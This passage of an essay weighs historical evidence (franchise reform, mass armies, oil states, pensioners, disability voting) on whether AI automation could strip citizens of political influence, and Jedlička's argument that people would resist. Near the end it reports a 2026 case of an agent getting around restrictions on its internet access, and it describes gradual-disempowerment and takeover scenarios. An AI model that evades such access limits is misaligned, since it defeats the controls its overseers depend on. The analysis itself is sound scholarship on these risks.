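If the threat arises in three years out of ten, the family averages 11.5 and does better to revolt while it can. The rich may promise to keep paying after the danger has passed, but the poor have no reason to believe them. Giving the poor the vote solves this problem, because a poor majority can then set taxes and get 15 every year. If the threat arises in eight years out of ten, the family averages 14 from handouts alone and has no reason to revolt. So a labour movement that is always strong may get welfare payments instead of power. Acemoglu and Robinson use this result to explain why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, introduced a welfare state long before it became a real democracy.

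The British record fits the theory fairly well. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the reform bill of 1831, told parliament that he was "reforming to preserve, not to overthrow". The resulting Act of 1832 still left about 23 million people without a vote. Riots in Hyde Park in 1866 preceded the next reform, which raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.5 million. Most of the new voters were in the towns, where Disraeli's Conservatives were weak, and the party lost the next election. This weighs against the view of some historians that the reform came from party competition, since the Conservatives might have hoped for grateful new voters.

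Aidt and Jensen (2011), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, tested the theory on European countries between 1820 and 1938. Riots at home are a poor measure of the threat, because the same political quarrels may cause both riots and reform. They therefore counted revolutionary events in other countries, which would have frightened a government without arising from its own politics. In 12 western European countries, one extra event abroad was associated with an increase of just under 2 percentage points in the share of people who could vote. Because voting rights tend to last, they estimated the long-run effect at around 33 points. News of a foreign revolution may have encouraged local radicals as well as frightening their rulers, but either would have put pressure on the government.

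The history of armies helps separate fear of people from need for them. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) covers 13 great powers from 1600 to 2000. Before railways, an army of millions would have starved, because soldiers had to live off the surrounding land. Railways could carry enough food for such an army, and states began to mobilise up to a tenth of their people. Later, missiles and other precise weapons made huge armies less useful, and armies shrank again, although the evidence for the effect of missiles is weaker than for that of railways.

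Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues found in *The Martial Origins of Democracy* that conscription made it more likely that the vote would be extended to more men, but only in wartime. They found no link with other democratic reforms. If rulers had simply traded votes for soldiers, conscription should have widened the vote in peacetime too. The finding fits a bargain in which governments make concessions when they urgently need soldiers, but wartime governments may also have extended the vote because they feared that the many men they had armed would turn on them.

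### Did people lose the vote when rulers stopped needing them?

The end of the mass army is a better test of what AI might do, because the people it made less useful could already vote. The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, partly because it was drafting 18-year-old men to fight in Vietnam. It ended the draft two years later and left the voting age at 18. Britain had stopped calling men up in 1960 and didn't take away their vote either.

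Ordinary citizens may have lost influence in less visible ways after the era of mass armies. Onorato and colleagues cite research linking the mass wars of the twentieth century to higher taxes on the rich, and many countries later cut those taxes. Other causes, such as competition to attract investment, could also explain the cuts. People also remained useful as workers and taxpayers, so this case tests only the loss of their military role, which is one of several roles that AI might replace.

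Acemoglu and Robinson's model can't show whether people would keep the vote, because it assumes that once granted, it can't be taken away. France, one of their own historical examples, gave all men the vote after the revolution of 1848, but by 1850 a more conservative parliament had taken it from 2.8 million of them.

In the American South, too, usefulness was not enough to protect voters. Louisiana had more than 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896 but only about 1,300 in 1904, after the state introduced new voting rules. White landowners still depended heavily on Black workers, but the federal government no longer protected those workers' rights, and armed white groups had made it dangerous to vote. Black southerners got effective protection for their votes in 1965, after a mass movement had won support in the rest of the country.

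Women's suffrage is hard to explain with theories that elites extend the vote because they fear revolution. British suffragettes bombed railway stations and cut telegraph lines, but Acemoglu and Robinson don't think they seriously threatened a revolution, and they attribute British women's votes mostly to changed attitudes. Women's work during the First World War may have helped, but the law of 1918 gave the vote only to women over 30, which excluded many of the young women who had made artillery shells.

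Rulers often shared power under pressure, which war sometimes increased, but people's economic usefulness alone explains fairly little of this. That weakens the simplest version of the argument about AI, in which people lose their jobs and then their votes. Automated police and armies are more worrying, because rulers' fear seems to have mattered a great deal and these forces would give governments less to fear.

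### Living off oil

Some governments already rely on money they don't have to collect from their citizens. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those that depended on oil exports were less democratic, and not only in the Middle East. A government with oil money can keep taxes low and spend generously, so people have less reason to demand a say in government. It can also pay for large security forces. And a country can get rich from oil without moving many people into the skilled jobs that tend to make them better organised and more demanding.

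Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Countries with and without oil differ in many other ways, and a badly run dictatorship may depend on oil because it has failed to develop anything else. Haber and Menaldo therefore followed countries over time, in some cases from 1800, to see whether each became less democratic as it relied more on oil and minerals. In general, the countries did not, and some of the results even suggested that resources helped democracy.

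Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that most of this long period was unsuitable for testing oil's effect on democracy. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from poorer countries' oil. After governments took over the industry, oil did make dictatorships less likely to become democratic. The reply is convincing because a government can't fund itself with money that goes to a foreign company.

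But the reply is about dictatorships that stayed dictatorships. People who worry about AI mostly want to know whether existing democracies would survive, and the oil states are weaker evidence on that question. Norway was a well-established democracy when it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it still is. Venezuela, which had oil throughout, held competitive elections for four decades before its democracy broke down.

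Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine extend the argument to AI in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They expect governments and companies that earn their money from AI to lose their reasons for investing in people, much as rulers with oil can neglect schools. They want developers to build AI that makes people more useful rather than replacing them, and democratic institutions to be strengthened before the change comes. Making people more useful would preserve their bargaining power only while a person with an AI system did better than the system alone, and on some tasks adding a person already makes the results worse.

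*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI by the amount of text it processes, draws the same comparison and urges governments to pass the tax before they lose interest in their citizens. The tax could fund people's incomes, but it would also make the government depend on AI for its revenue, which is the situation the paper warns about. Putting some of the money into a fund that citizens owned directly might help, if later governments left the fund alone.

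The paper also claims that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong. Citizens there generally get free health care and schooling, and many have government jobs. They have little say over how their rulers govern, so their disempowerment is closer to relative than absolute.

The rulers of oil states still need human soldiers, police and clerks, so AI could free a government from depending on its people much more completely than oil does. In the Gulf, though, good treatment depends on citizenship rather than usefulness. Roughly nine in ten residents of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are foreigners, who do most of the work, can't vote and can lose their right to stay. The citizens are less necessary to the economy but receive most of its benefits, because the state regards them as its own people. Humans would be in a similar position to these citizens if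 AI systems did the work and the state still belonged to humans.

### Voters whose work nobody needs

Pensioners are the clearest evidence that people can keep their political influence after they stop working. Since 2011, Britain's "triple lock" has normally raised the state pension each year by the highest of inflation, wage growth or 2.5%. Over much of that period, governments froze or cut many benefits for working-age families.

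Affection can't fully explain this difference, since people presumably love their children at least as much as their parents. Pensioners can vote, unlike children, and older people in Britain are much more likely to vote than young adults. Votes can therefore protect people who no longer produce anything. But votes didn't stop Greece from cutting pensions repeatedly after 2010, when it depended on foreign lenders who wanted lower spending and didn't answer to Greek voters. A government that depended on a few AI companies for its revenue might have to make similar choices.

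Spain went further in 2018 and gave the vote back to about 100,000 people whom courts had barred from voting because of an intellectual disability or mental illness. Germany and France made similar changes the following year. These voters could not have started a revolution, and no government needed their taxes. Disability organisations and families had campaigned for years, relying heavily on a United Nations convention that promises disabled people equal political rights. Kulveit and colleagues leave little room for this kind of reform, in which a more capable majority gives people influence simply because it thinks they are entitled to it.

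But the reform required other Spaniards to give up almost nothing. The new voters made up about 0.3% of the electorate and had no common programme, so they were very unlikely to change who governed. Humans who wanted to keep directing a civilisation run by AI would be asking for much more.

Family ties probably explain some of the generosity towards both groups. Hanson points out that workers support retirees partly because they have parents and expect to grow old. Similar reasons apply to disabled people, since anyone can have a disabled child or suffer a brain injury. Brain emulations would have some of the same ties at first, because they would remember human parents and might have human children, but AI systems would have none.

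AI systems might still care about people. Developers train them on human writing and can try to make them sympathetic, which may produce a concern for humans that doesn't depend on family ties. But sympathy between different classes of minds has so far brought the less capable protection rather than power. People protect gorillas, for example, without giving them a say in where roads go. This comparison is probably too pessimistic, though, because humans could tell AI systems exactly what they wanted.

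Spain's reform also rests on the principle that people don't have to pass a test of ability to vote. If AI systems ever got the vote, that principle would protect humans from being excluded as less capable, but AI systems could still outnumber them. Eight billion humans would cast less than 1% of the votes in an electorate that included a trillion AI systems. Humans would need reserved seats, a veto or a rule against counting copies, and whoever held the majority would have to respect that protection.

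### Would people let it happen?

The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios treat people as onlookers. He accepts that the economy, culture and the state affect one another, but notes that Kulveit and colleagues describe only effects that worsen the loss of influence. He thinks they leave out how people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back.

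Interpretation matters because people act on what they believe. If enough customers think a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. A prediction can also prevent what it predicts. If people expect AI to take away their influence, they may restrict AI long before it could do so. Jedlička calls this kind of sudden social change a "social singularity", in which the expectation of a technological breakthrough disrupts society and changes the technology's course before the breakthrough arrives.

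He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has stricter rules on AI and more generous social insurance than the United States, while China's government controls both companies and public debate more tightly. AI might also create a divide within countries between those who earn their living from it and those who have lost their jobs or independence to it.

A simple calculation shows how much resistance could matter. Suppose that automation removes a fixed fraction of people's remaining influence each year. People win some influence back, and they win back more when they have lost a lot, which gives them a reason to resist, and when they still have a lot, which gives them the means. If influence is a share between 0 and 1, then:

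yearly change = (resistance × influence × (1 − influence)) − (loss rate × influence)

With a loss rate of 0.1 and resistance of 0.2, influence falls from 1 and settles at one half. It falls towards zero if resistance is only 0.05, or if resistance stays at 0.2 but faster automation doubles the loss rate. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how resistance can slow the decline and, if it is strong enough relative to the loss rate, stop it before influence reaches zero.

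Jedlička's historical examples are similarly mixed. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. Neither group stopped mechanisation. But Acemoglu and Robinson include both in the unrest that led to the Reform Act of 1832, so they may still have helped change the political system. The Act gave votes mainly to the middle class, and most labourers had to wait another half century.

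Kulveit and colleagues could reply that they consider resistance, since they expect automated security forces to suppress it. They also list possible remedies, including limits on what AI may own or decide, and AI delegates to represent people's interests. But they mention revolt only briefly and assume that AI will already be strong enough to prevent it. Jedlička is right that people may act much earlier. Hollywood writers did so in 2023, when they struck for nearly five months and won limits on studios' use of AI. They won partly because the studios still needed them, so this kind of resistance may stop working if automation succeeds.

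AI companies themselves slowed down at times in 2026. OpenAI paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI stopped further training and testing of its most capable models with tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The same month, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for outside evaluators and a coordinated pace of development. Anthropic's 14-day limit on using new models for research followed in November.

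These pauses support Jedlička's claim that dangerous developments can provoke a response that slows them down. But the companies were mostly reacting to break-ins and escapes, which are easy to notice, and gradual disempowerment might never produce such an incident. An office could replace a tenth of its staff with AI every year without anyone ever having to decide whether people should still run it.

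The companies also made these decisions themselves and could reverse them. Governments could have required companies to slow down, but the accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed in September was voluntary. It covers internal controls and outside auditors, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Neither the pauses nor the accord gave workers or voters a lasting say in how far automation should go.

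Jedlička doesn't claim that resistance would succeed. Governments may suppress an uprising and come out of it stronger, and he accepts that the gradual scenario could unfold for years before unrest suddenly interrupted it. Much would then depend on whether a general strike could still bring a country to a halt when the unrest came.
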